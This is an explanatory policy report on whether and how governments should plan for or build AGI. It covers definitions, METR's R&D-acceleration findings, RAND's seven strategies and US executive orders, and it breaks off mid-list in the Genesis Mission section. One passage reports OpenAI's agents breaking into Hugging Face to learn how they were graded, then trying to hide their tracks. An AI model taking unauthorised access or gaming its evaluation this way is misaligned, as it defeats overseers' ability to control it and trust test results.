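# Artificial General Intelligence in National Strategy: The Case for an Apollo-Style Programme and How Governments Could Prepare

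## What does it mean to put AGI in a national strategy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Most national AI strategies deal with how to fund research on existing AI, regulate products that use it and train people to work with it. In the past few years, some governments and a larger number of their advisers have begun to treat AGI as something states should plan for separately. A few want the state to build it, through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings.

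So far, the effort to build AGI has come from frontier developers, the private companies that make the most capable AI models. They spend their own and their investors' money, and at least one of the largest, OpenAI, has made AGI its stated mission. A government that puts AGI in its strategy is therefore planning around a technology that others are trying to build and that has no universally accepted definition.

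### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's use, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg is now at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which recounts this history. The paper adds that people now use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

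The definition most directly connected to US policymaking comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second requirement is stricter, because a system could equal an ordinary competent adult in every domain and still lose to the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiating. Since the commission joined the two requirements with "and", its definition, read literally, sets the threshold for AGI about where most people would put superintelligence.

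OpenAI's charter set a lower, economic bar by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much weaker than "every", and an official could at least try to check the claim against labour statistics. But OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which seems hard to audit. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". The principles he published for the company in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

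Researchers at Google DeepMind took another approach in 2023 with "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, which outperforms every human. Level 4 means performing at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The table places the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 for narrow tasks, but lists level 4 for general systems as "not yet achieved". With a scale like this, a government can plan different preparations for different levels instead of waiting for a single threshold.

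The follow-up by Burnell and colleagues divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each one, giving the same tests to a sample of people, and plotting where the system falls in the human range. A system could score far above most people in reasoning but below the median in social cognition, and they expect such a system to struggle with at least some real-world work. "Levels of AGI" compared machines with skilled adults, but the newer proposal uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who are easier to outperform at most skilled work.

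Security specialists tend to define AGI by its effects. In September 2025, about 80 officials, researchers and industry people met in the US Capitol for a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). One speaker defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation", meaning one that substantially accelerates AI research. Another described it as millions of programmers limited only by compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Participants preferred such definitions because a state has to respond to what a system makes possible, and a high score on a law school entrance test is weak evidence of that.

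Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how AI was affecting research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the gain. If a doubling counts as substantial, Anthropic's systems meet the roundtable speaker's definition.

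Anthropic's internal systems almost certainly fail the commission's definition. When METR asked publicly available models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's internal systems may be better than the public ones, but because the definition covers "every task", one failure of that kind is enough to fail it. OpenAI's definition is harder to apply, since the answer depends on how much of the world's paid work one thinks of as physical. The definition by effect can be read strictly, as automating research, or loosely, as doubling its speed while people still direct it.

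### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It belongs at the top of the "Levels of AGI" scale, and AGI can begin well below that.

How long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence is an open question. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two claims that readers of METR's assessment had conflated. The first is that AI will soon carry out all of AI research without people. The second is that progress would then feed on itself until it produced superintelligence. Davidson took the assessment as strong evidence for the first claim but only moderate evidence for the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow that progress. A government might have years to adjust after getting AGI, or it might get superintelligence soon afterwards. If a plan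 uses one word for both, readers cannot tell which case it is meant for.

The US government has made the vocabulary more confusing. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The label therefore covers ordinary AI, probably including spam filters, and a federal paper on "SI" may concern a chatbot in a benefits office rather than superintelligence. John Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted at once that the new name was already a term of art. The confusion spread quickly. The summary above Jennifer Dickey's *AI by any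 other name*, an article written to help lawyers distinguish the terms, spells the official label as one word.

### Naming, preparing and building

When people say that a government should "take AGI seriously", they may mean that it should name AGI in its plans, prepare its institutions for AGI, or build AGI itself.

Naming AGI means using the term in a strategy, a law or an official's job description, ideally with a definition. This takes little effort and may not lead to any action, but it gives civil servants permission to spend working hours on something that may never happen. In early 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, in its memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, complained that the United States had "no explicitly named national AGI program", while Beijing had two institutes openly pursuing AGI. The think tank took this as a sign of which government was better organised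 to benefit. That inference seems weak, since an outsider can learn little from an institute's research goal about whether the tax office or the army is ready for AGI.

Preparing for AGI is mostly administrative work. The options that the Federation of American Scientists drew from its roundtable include government capacity to test models independently, war games about AI that escapes its operators' control, channels for developers to report incidents, and a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. An agency could do all of this without using the term AGI or training a model. The policy institute RAND has built a research programme around this kind of preparation. The programme's leaders, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, assume in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that companies may be close to AGI and ask how the US government should respond. They accept that the timing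 is uncertain and that AGI may not arrive at all, but they worry that a government that rules it out will have no ideas to work with if it does arrive.

Building AGI as a national strategy means running a publicly led and funded programme with its own goal, budget and management. The state need not write the code itself; the USCC's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "acquiring" AGI, for instance, would work largely through contracts with companies. Proposals draw on different historical models. A Manhattan-style programme would be secret, centralised and aimed at security, while an Apollo-style programme would be public, civilian-led and meant to benefit society as a whole. Advocates sometimes mix the two. The Special Competitive Studies Project, for example, asked for "moonshot" programmes patterned on the Manhattan Project.

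Each of the three can happen without the others. A defence ministry could fund ever larger models from a cyber budget without mentioning AGI in any public document. A state could build AGI while its revenue still depends on taxing wages. A small country that will never train a frontier model still has to decide what to do about its schools and courts. A minister can mention AGI in a speech and do nothing further.

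Preparing for AGI should be distinguished from building it, because people often treat an argument for one as an argument for the other. Evidence that AGI is close is a reason for governments to prepare, but it is not by itself a reason to build. It may even weaken the case for building, because a public programme has less to add if companies are about to succeed. Conversely, believing that a state-run laboratory would be a disaster is not a reason to oppose preparations such as a labour ministry plan.

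### Where AI stands in December 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it succeeds at 50% of the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in November 2026. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

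The measure is easy to misuse. A ten-hour horizon, for example, means success on only half the attempts at ten-hour tasks, and few employers would accept that rate on work they could not check. The tasks also favour what AI does best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Judgment is harder to reward, which is consistent with the poor results on METR's test-design task. It is still unclear how far the gains on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that require judgment.

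METR's assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on policy. At the September 2025 roundtable, participants could still describe frontier systems as tools that largely assisted human workers and depended on human direction. Little more than a year later, METR attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI itself. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

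This is roughly why AGI is now a question for government ministries as well as academic seminars. Five years ago, officials who asked about AGI were asking for a forecast, but now they can point to an effect that evaluators have tried to measure inside a working company and to a trend that could advance substantially within one budget cycle. The best evidence about both is privately held, and governments that want to see it will have to decide on what terms to ask for it.

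### How the idea entered policy

- **2021:** Final report of the US National Security Commission on AI.
- **December 2023:** RAND's Geopolitics of AGI initiative.
- **November 2024:** The USCC's recommendation to Congress.
- **January 2025:** The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo to the president.
- **July 2025:** The White House's AI Action Plan.
- **September 2025:** The AGI roundtable in the US Capitol.
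- **24 November 2025:** Executive Order 14363, in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).
- **2 June 2026:** Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- **29 September 2026:** Executive Order 14434, on the term "Super Intelligence".
- **October 2026:** The "Super Intelligence Force", reported by Claire Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

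## Should governments plan for AGI explicitly?

Most advocates of an explicit plan reason that AGI could do enormous good or harm, that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that governments need years to build the capacity to deal with it. A government that waits for certainty may therefore start too late. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the same point about AI in general in 2021, when its chair and vice chair quoted a maxim: "When your knowledge is greatest, the scope for action has often disappeared."

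### Uncertainty and lead time

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that AI forecasts differ widely. Many leaders of frontier developers expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow and get more data and compute, and if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal thinks progress will take new breakthroughs and different types of models. He also warns that developers understand their models better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared.

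Public capacity grows slowly by comparison. A new unit for testing AI models needs a budget, a legal basis, secure premises and specialists who could usually earn more elsewhere. The time horizons that METR measures have doubled roughly every four months among recent models. If the unit took two years to set up and that pace continued, time horizons would double six times before it opened, a 64-fold increase. If the leading model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time when the budget passed, its successor at the unit's opening would complete 640-hour tasks, about four months of full-time work, at the same success rate. The trend may not hold that long, but the officials planning the unit cannot know in advance whether it will.

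Leaders also seldom choose their crises. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, and that Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled the United States back in. Both presidents had armed forces, diplomats and intelligence agencies to respond with, but a president facing an AGI crisis would need some institutions that hardly exist yet.

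Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a technology that forced states to rethink their security, but states had time to adapt to them. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945 and did not send a ballistic missile submarine on patrol until 1960. According to an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, nuclear strategists could adapt as they went, but strategists may not have that chance with AGI.

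### A worked example

Suppose a government can set up a unit to test advanced models and handle AI emergencies. The unit costs c = $2 billion, takes four years to build, and would avert a loss of D = $100 billion in a particular kind of crisis. If p is the chance that the crisis happens, the unit saves pD on average. It is worth building when pD is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c/D.

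With these invented figures, the threshold is 2%. An official who puts the chance of a crisis at 10% expects that spending $2 billion will save $10 billion, a net gain of $8 billion, even though the official thinks the crisis will probably never happen.

The calculation so far leaves out time. The government could wait for a clear warning before spending the money, which is cheaper if the crisis never happens. But a unit that takes four years to build won't help if the warning comes only one year before the crisis. Let q be the chance that, if the crisis comes, the warning arrives at least four years earlier. Waiting saves an average of c(1 − p), here $1.8 billion, that would have been spent on an unused unit. It also costs pD(1 − q), the average loss from late warnings, which is $10 billion times the chance of a short warning. Waiting is better only if the chance of a short warning is below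 18%.

If the official puts the chance of a crisis at 3%, the unit still passes the 2% test, but waiting is better unless the chance of a short warning is above roughly 65%. So someone who thinks AGI is unlikely and expects plenty of notice is consistent in wanting to wait, and pointing out that the stakes are high does not rebut their position.

The formula is easy to abuse in other ways. D must include only the loss that the unit would prevent. If the unit could avert only a tenth of the $100 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 10% chance of the crisis no longer justifies the spending. The cost c must include any harm the project does. That harm is small for a testing unit but could be very large for a programme to build AGI, if it provoked a rival. Anyone can also justify almost any project by imagining a big enough D, so a finance ministry has good reason to ask how the planners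 arrived at it.

### Vague terms, bad forecasts and interested parties

Some critics doubt that "AGI" means enough to plan around. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that mythical language about AI, both utopian and apocalyptic, distorts people's understanding and misdirects policy. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog post about one of RAND's AGI strategies, objects on more practical grounds that a state cannot recognise when "the transition to AGI" has begun if its strategy lacks thresholds or measurable indicators.

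Planners can avoid much of the dispute over what intelligence is by writing the plan around specific abilities and their effects. A labour ministry could prepare for software that does most clerical work more cheaply than clerks, and a defence ministry for agents that find and exploit software flaws without human help. If plans can be written this way, it is fair to ask why anyone needs the term "AGI".

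The best reason, I would suggest to a sceptical minister, is that separate plans share assumptions that AGI would break all at once.

Officials planning for the automation of clerical work usually assume that clerks can retrain for other jobs, and treasuries assume that wages in other jobs will keep producing tax revenue. If AI matched people at nearly all intellectual work, both assumptions could fail within the same few years. Officials who plan for one AI ability at a time are unlikely to notice this risk.

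The record of AI forecasting is poor too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His error is a good reason to distrust anyone's date, but it does not show that AGI is far off, because sceptics have also misjudged the pace. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists who doubt most predictions of explosive progress, write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Because AGI could arrive earlier or later than forecast, bad forecasts weaken a plan that depends on a particular date, say 2028, much more than one that allows for a wide range of dates.

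A third complaint is that the technology leaders who predict superintelligence stand to gain from being believed. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses them of presenting it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. A government that believes them may offer contracts, cheap power or light regulation. They also hold most of the expertise. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year.

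AI developers have a conflict of interest when they say AGI is near, but they may still be right. A government that relies on them for evidence has more reason to start by hiring its own testers and economists. A proposal to fund those hires also deserves less suspicion than one to subsidise the developers' data centres.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to planning around AGI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the habit, common to optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species. Readers misunderstood them often enough that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal"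 does not mean mundane or predictable either.

Their central claim is that human and organisational change, more than progress in AI itself, will limit how fast society transforms. The latest statement of the view is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which uses medicine as its example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so discovering many more molecules would not produce a flood of cures. Kapoor and colleagues treat this limit as the starting point for analysis, then ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe.

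They therefore recommend a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI models with human intentions is only one, and say that resilience "must become central". For a government, that would mean hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack, or welfare systems that can absorb a wave of redundancies. Such measures help against many shocks, so governments can justify them without predicting AGI. A RAND paper of July 2026 recommends a similar approach, modelled on civil defence and the terrorism preparations that followed September 11, with roles for firms, local governments and national governments.

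In the worked example, Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect arguing that q is high. If AI changes the world only as fast as institutions adopt it, governments will see most of the trouble coming. They think the events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. The agents were bad at covering their tracks and still far from able to cause serious harm, but the public still reacted fiercely, so the incident looks like an early warning that worked.

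The same events also count against them, as they partly acknowledge. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. Slow adoption offers little protection against such attacks, since the victim does not need to have adopted AI. Their argument seems stronger for harms that have to pass through employers, courts or regulators than for damage that software can do directly.

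It is harder to say how much AGI would speed up adoption itself. Much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from work such as rewriting procedures, connecting old databases and training staff. AGI could by definition do most of the intellectual part of this work, but it could not as easily supply public trust or change a law. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they want to test it. Their first results suggested that AI could not yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that the leading agents produced. METR's finding that AI had sped up work at Anthropic does not contradict this, because an assistant can double a laboratory's pace without being able to choose a good research question.

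So the disagreement is smaller than the labels make it seem. Reforming clinical trials or unemployment insurance takes years, so slow institutions are a reason to begin early as well as a reason to stay calm. But general resilience does not determine who may order a developer to stop a training run, or what replaces income tax if wages fall in most professions at once. Those questions need a plan that mentions AGI, or at least describes it.

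### No-regrets actions and their limits

A no-regrets action is a step worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. Hiring AI specialists into government is the standard example. Ministers will urgently need their advice if AGI comes soon, and the specialists can still keep departments from buying bad chatbots if it never does.

Suppose the $2 billion testing unit in the earlier example would also produce $1.5 billion of ordinary benefits, such as better procurement, even if no crisis occurred. Its value in a crisis would then have to cover only the remaining $0.5 billion, so the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.5%. If the ordinary benefits reached $2 billion, the threshold would fall to zero, and people who disagree completely about AGI could vote for the same budget.

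There are several lists of such actions. CFG, a European think tank, recommends measures meant to work whichever AI future unfolds. It wants the European Union to unify its capital markets, pay AI experts in government close to what industry pays, set up special zones for building compute, and create agile research agencies like those Britain and Germany already have. It also wants governments to protect their tax bases against AI displacing labour. The RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* summarises a more social list by RAND's Michael Mazarr. He would build AI competence in the public sector and AI skills across society, use AI and targeted laws to improve the information people receive, combine AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy, and support uses of AI that widen opportunity.

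Governments could regret some of the measures on these lists. Compute zones could look like a mistake if demand fell or local electricity bills rose, and a new tax always leaves some people worse off. A fair test is to ask what a measure would return if AGI never came, and whether a minister would defend it on that basis alone. Many measures would probably turn out to be cheap insurance, which is still worth having, but its value depends on p.

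Reducing some dangers also increases others. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an exercise about possible AI futures, lists both economic and military decline if countries adopt AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of people from decisions if they adopt it too much. A government that pushes AI into every ministry reduces the first danger but increases the second. Better information would help it choose how fast to adopt AI, but no speed would eliminate both dangers.

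Whether to build AGI is the clearest example of a question that no-regrets thinking cannot settle. If AGI is far off, a national programme may waste a great deal of money. If AGI is near and hard to control, the programme could help cause a disaster. If it is near and controllable, a government that stayed out might regret leaving it to a rival or to private companies. For now, putting off the decision has the same practical effect as deciding not to build.

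An essay in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks this kind of choice into three yes-or-no questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and a crash programme looks sensible in only some of them. If rivals can copy quickly, for example, the country that pays for the breakthrough may lead only briefly.

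Ethics may rule out some answers even while the facts are disputed. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) starts from the premise that leaders owe special protection to their own citizens but also have a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. It concludes that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit. This would forbid a programme that offered large national gains at an appreciable risk of global catastrophe. The principle is less helpful when each side believes the other's policy is the one that carries the risk, as is roughly the case in the debate about building AGI.

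### RAND's seven strategies

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, an attempt to organise these disagreements. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in the newsletter *Import AI 473*, the choice of strategy depends on five uncertainties.

- **Danger proximity:** how soon AI becomes so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits.
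- **Coexistence feasibility:** whether people and advanced AI can reach a stable equilibrium.
- **Restraint feasibility:** whether people can cooperate to hold back AI development.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** whether one actor can build a lead that lets it dictate terms to the rest.
- **Suppression feasibility:** whether technology controls can hold down AI programmes at home or in rival countries.

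RAND sorts seven strategies into three families. Coexistence contains Dominance, Co-Development and Preparedness. Denial contains Moratorium, Deterrence and Continuity of Society. Acceleration is the only strategy in the third family. The beliefs in the right-hand column are inferred from Clark's descriptions.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Beliefs that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts | A decisive lead is possible, and the United States can keep it |
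| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute and monitoring | Coexistence with AI is possible, and rivals can cooperate |
| Preparedness | Use voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent testing and incident reports, and build the capacity to recover from accidents | Coexistence is possible, and informal coordination is enough |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Danger is close, and restraint is possible |
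| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development, and prevent or even destroy foreign programmes | Danger is close, voluntary restraint fails, and suppression works |
| Continuity of Society | Create scattered, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI threats | Coexistence is impossible, and prevention has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid iteration to produce safety as a by-product | Constraining AI is more dangerous than developing it |

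"Coexistence" refers to people living with AI, so that family can include a strategy of suppressing foreign rivals. "Deterrence" also has a broader meaning than usual, since it includes destroying foreign programmes if threats fail.

The scheme helps identify what two officials disagree about. Suppose both think danger is close, but only one believes that China would keep to an agreement. That official can support a Moratorium, while the other has to consider Deterrence or Preparedness. More evidence about how close the danger is would not resolve their disagreement, but a reliable way to check what foreign data centres are doing might.

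As this last example suggests, governments can change the answers to some of these open questions. Restraint becomes more feasible when inspectors can verify it, as does coexistence when researchers learn to control advanced AI. How close the danger is depends partly on how fast countries choose to develop AI.

### Freedom of Action

RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its choices open, but does not pick one of the seven. The approach, called Freedom of Action, aims to secure American advantage and ensure that humanity survives "with agency". Clark describes four parts of it.

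1. Build a human-AI ecosystem, by investing in AI safety, tools that preserve human agency, ways to share the benefits, and preparations for disruption.
2. Build a security architecture, with the means to see what AI systems and compute exist at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, and regulators who understand the subject.
3. Overhaul the national security institutions so that they can use AI and cope with what it changes.
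4. Help citizens, firms and governments respond, through better information for decision-makers, wider AI literacy, beneficial uses of AI, and break-glass plans, which are responses written in advance for a stated emergency.

In March, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had already called the ecosystem and the architecture interdependent prerequisites for benefiting from AI. People cannot build institutions for living with AI during a security crisis, so those institutions also require some stability among rivals. Much of Freedom of Action would also suit Narayanan and Kapoor, who might keep most of the budget but remove the word "superintelligence".

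Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark's company would have to comply with any restrictions the government imposed, though it could also gain from public spending on AI safety.

RAND's earlier typology instead concerns the aims of a national AI strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) thought the White House's AI Action Plan had left the United States without a comprehensive national strategy, and offered six archetypes to draw on. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists these as preserving responsible technological leadership, speeding up the use of AI at home, making the United States the hub of global AI networks,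 ensuring domestic safety, maximising the benefits for Americans, and maximising them for the world.

A government could pursue all six at once and debate how to divide the budget, but it could not pursue all seven of the later strategies, because it cannot both halt and accelerate frontier development. Mazarr and Agachi mainly asked what a country should want from AI, and thought its effects might take longer to emerge than some enthusiasts claim. The September paper allows for the possibility that advanced AI is too dangerous to have at all. The November list mostly assumes that the country wants more AI, which limits its use in deciding whether to build AGI.

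### AGI Rideout

A narrower military proposal came between the two, in April 2026. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about what states will do if they believe that whoever reaches AGI first gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival has less to gain from aggression. They do not propose winning the race or slowing it. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines made it likely that a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which left little reason to strike first.

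*Analytical Evaluation Report* lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller refuse to rely on: that the United States will reach AGI first, that the advantages will come quickly, that rivals will not attack to prevent them, that the lead will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33%.

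The same post says the strategy has sound instincts but criticises its central analogy to nuclear weapons, because AGI might improve itself and nuclear weapons do not. If a rival's AI kept increasing its lead, an intact industry and good countermeasures could keep the United States safe for a while without stopping it from becoming irrelevant later, so surviving the transition would only postpone defeat. This is a real weakness if AI progress speeds up further progress without running into compute shortages or slow adoption. If the rival's lead is temporary, the delay would give the United States the time it needs to catch up.

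The post also questions supporters' claim that Rideout is cheap. Dispersed data centres, spare equipment and two proposed agencies, one to respond to AI threats and one to gather intelligence on them, would take money and engineers from other work. Freedom of Action would take even more, because it tries to preserve many more choices.

### Is keeping options open a strategy?

Keeping options open can be better than building at once, if the government pays for the options. In the testing unit example, with a 10% chance of the crisis, suppose that spending $0.3 billion now on a core staff, draft laws and standing contracts would cut the remaining building time from four years to one, and that there is a 90% chance of at least one year's warning. This approach has a net value of about $8.5 billion, against $8 billion for building the whole unit at once. If the government saves the $0.3 billion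 and simply waits, which it could also describe as keeping its options open, it has a 30% chance of getting the four years' warning it would then need, and the value falls to $2.8 billion.

Keeping one option open can also undermine another. Suppressing Chinese AI to preserve the chance of Dominance makes it harder to invite China into a consortium later. Letting companies race ahead keeps Acceleration available but may use up the time in which a Moratorium would have worked. A government pursuing Freedom of Action therefore cannot treat all seven strategies equally. Investing in verification and safety would help several of them, but at some point the government has to give up one option to protect another.

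That point needs a rule, and none of the four parts, as Clark describes them, provides one. They would give a president better information and more tools, but would not determine what evidence should end the waiting or who should judge it. Freedom of Action is therefore a strategy for preparation, since it directs money to particular capacities now. On whether to build AGI, it is closer to a postponement, perhaps a justified one, until someone sets conditions and a review date.

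Flexibility also makes diplomacy harder. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead proposes committing to one plan, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. A government that followed this plan could be stuck with it even if its assumptions proved wrong, but other countries would know what the government was asking of them. They have less reason to accept limits on their own AI from a government that openly keeps Dominance as an option.

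## What has the United States done so far?

The United States has no programme to build AGI. Only one of its main official acts on AI mentions AGI, and Congress passed it as part of a defence bill. The White House has published a plan, launched a large programme of AI for science, invited companies to let it test their models, renamed the technology and set up a task force. Some of these measures would help if AGI arrived, but officials have rarely given that as a reason for them.

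| Date | Act | Names AGI? | Prepares for it? | Builds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No | In part | No, but it helps companies that are trying |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | No | Indirectly | No |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Steering Committee | Yes | Yes, for the armed forces | No |
| June 2026 | Executive order on frontier models | No | In part, through voluntary testing | No |
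| September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" order and company accord | No | Barely | No |
| October 2026 | "Super Intelligence Force" | No | In part | No |

### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump gave three of his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. His order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and kept the broad definition of AI already in federal law. A country can dominate with fairly weak AI if everyone else's is weaker, so the advisers had no particular reason to ask what AGI would require.

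America's AI Action Plan came out that July, with more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It doesn't use the term AGI, but some of its recommendations would be useful in an AGI crisis. The White House wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks. It wanted the Labor Department to set up a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs and plan for a range of outcomes. It also wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to compute in a national emergency, which is close to a contingency plan.

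These were recommendations to agencies and came without new money. The White House has also given them little prominence since. The list of AI achievements in its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) sums up the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations.

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI technology. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* features three orders, including these two. Faster permits help frontier developers build the data centres they need to train larger models. In that limited sense the government is already helping to build AGI, although it has no programme to do so and has not decided to pursue it.

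### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order's opening lines, in the Federal Register, describe America as being in a race for global dominance in AI, but the White House justified the programme mostly on scientific grounds. It argued that scientific progress had slowed and that drug approvals had fallen even as research budgets rose, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*.

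The order put the Department of Energy in charge because the department runs the 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Energy Secretary Chris Wright must combine their data, computing and expertise into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models on federal data and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model trained on past measurements might propose thousands of candidates. A supercomputer would simulate them, a robotic laboratory would make the most promising few, and the results would go back into the model. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the effort includes 15 federal agencies, along with companies and universities.

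The order gave Wright a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

1. By 23 January 2026 (60 days), list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the mission to tackle.
2. By 22 February (90 days), identify the computing resources available to it.
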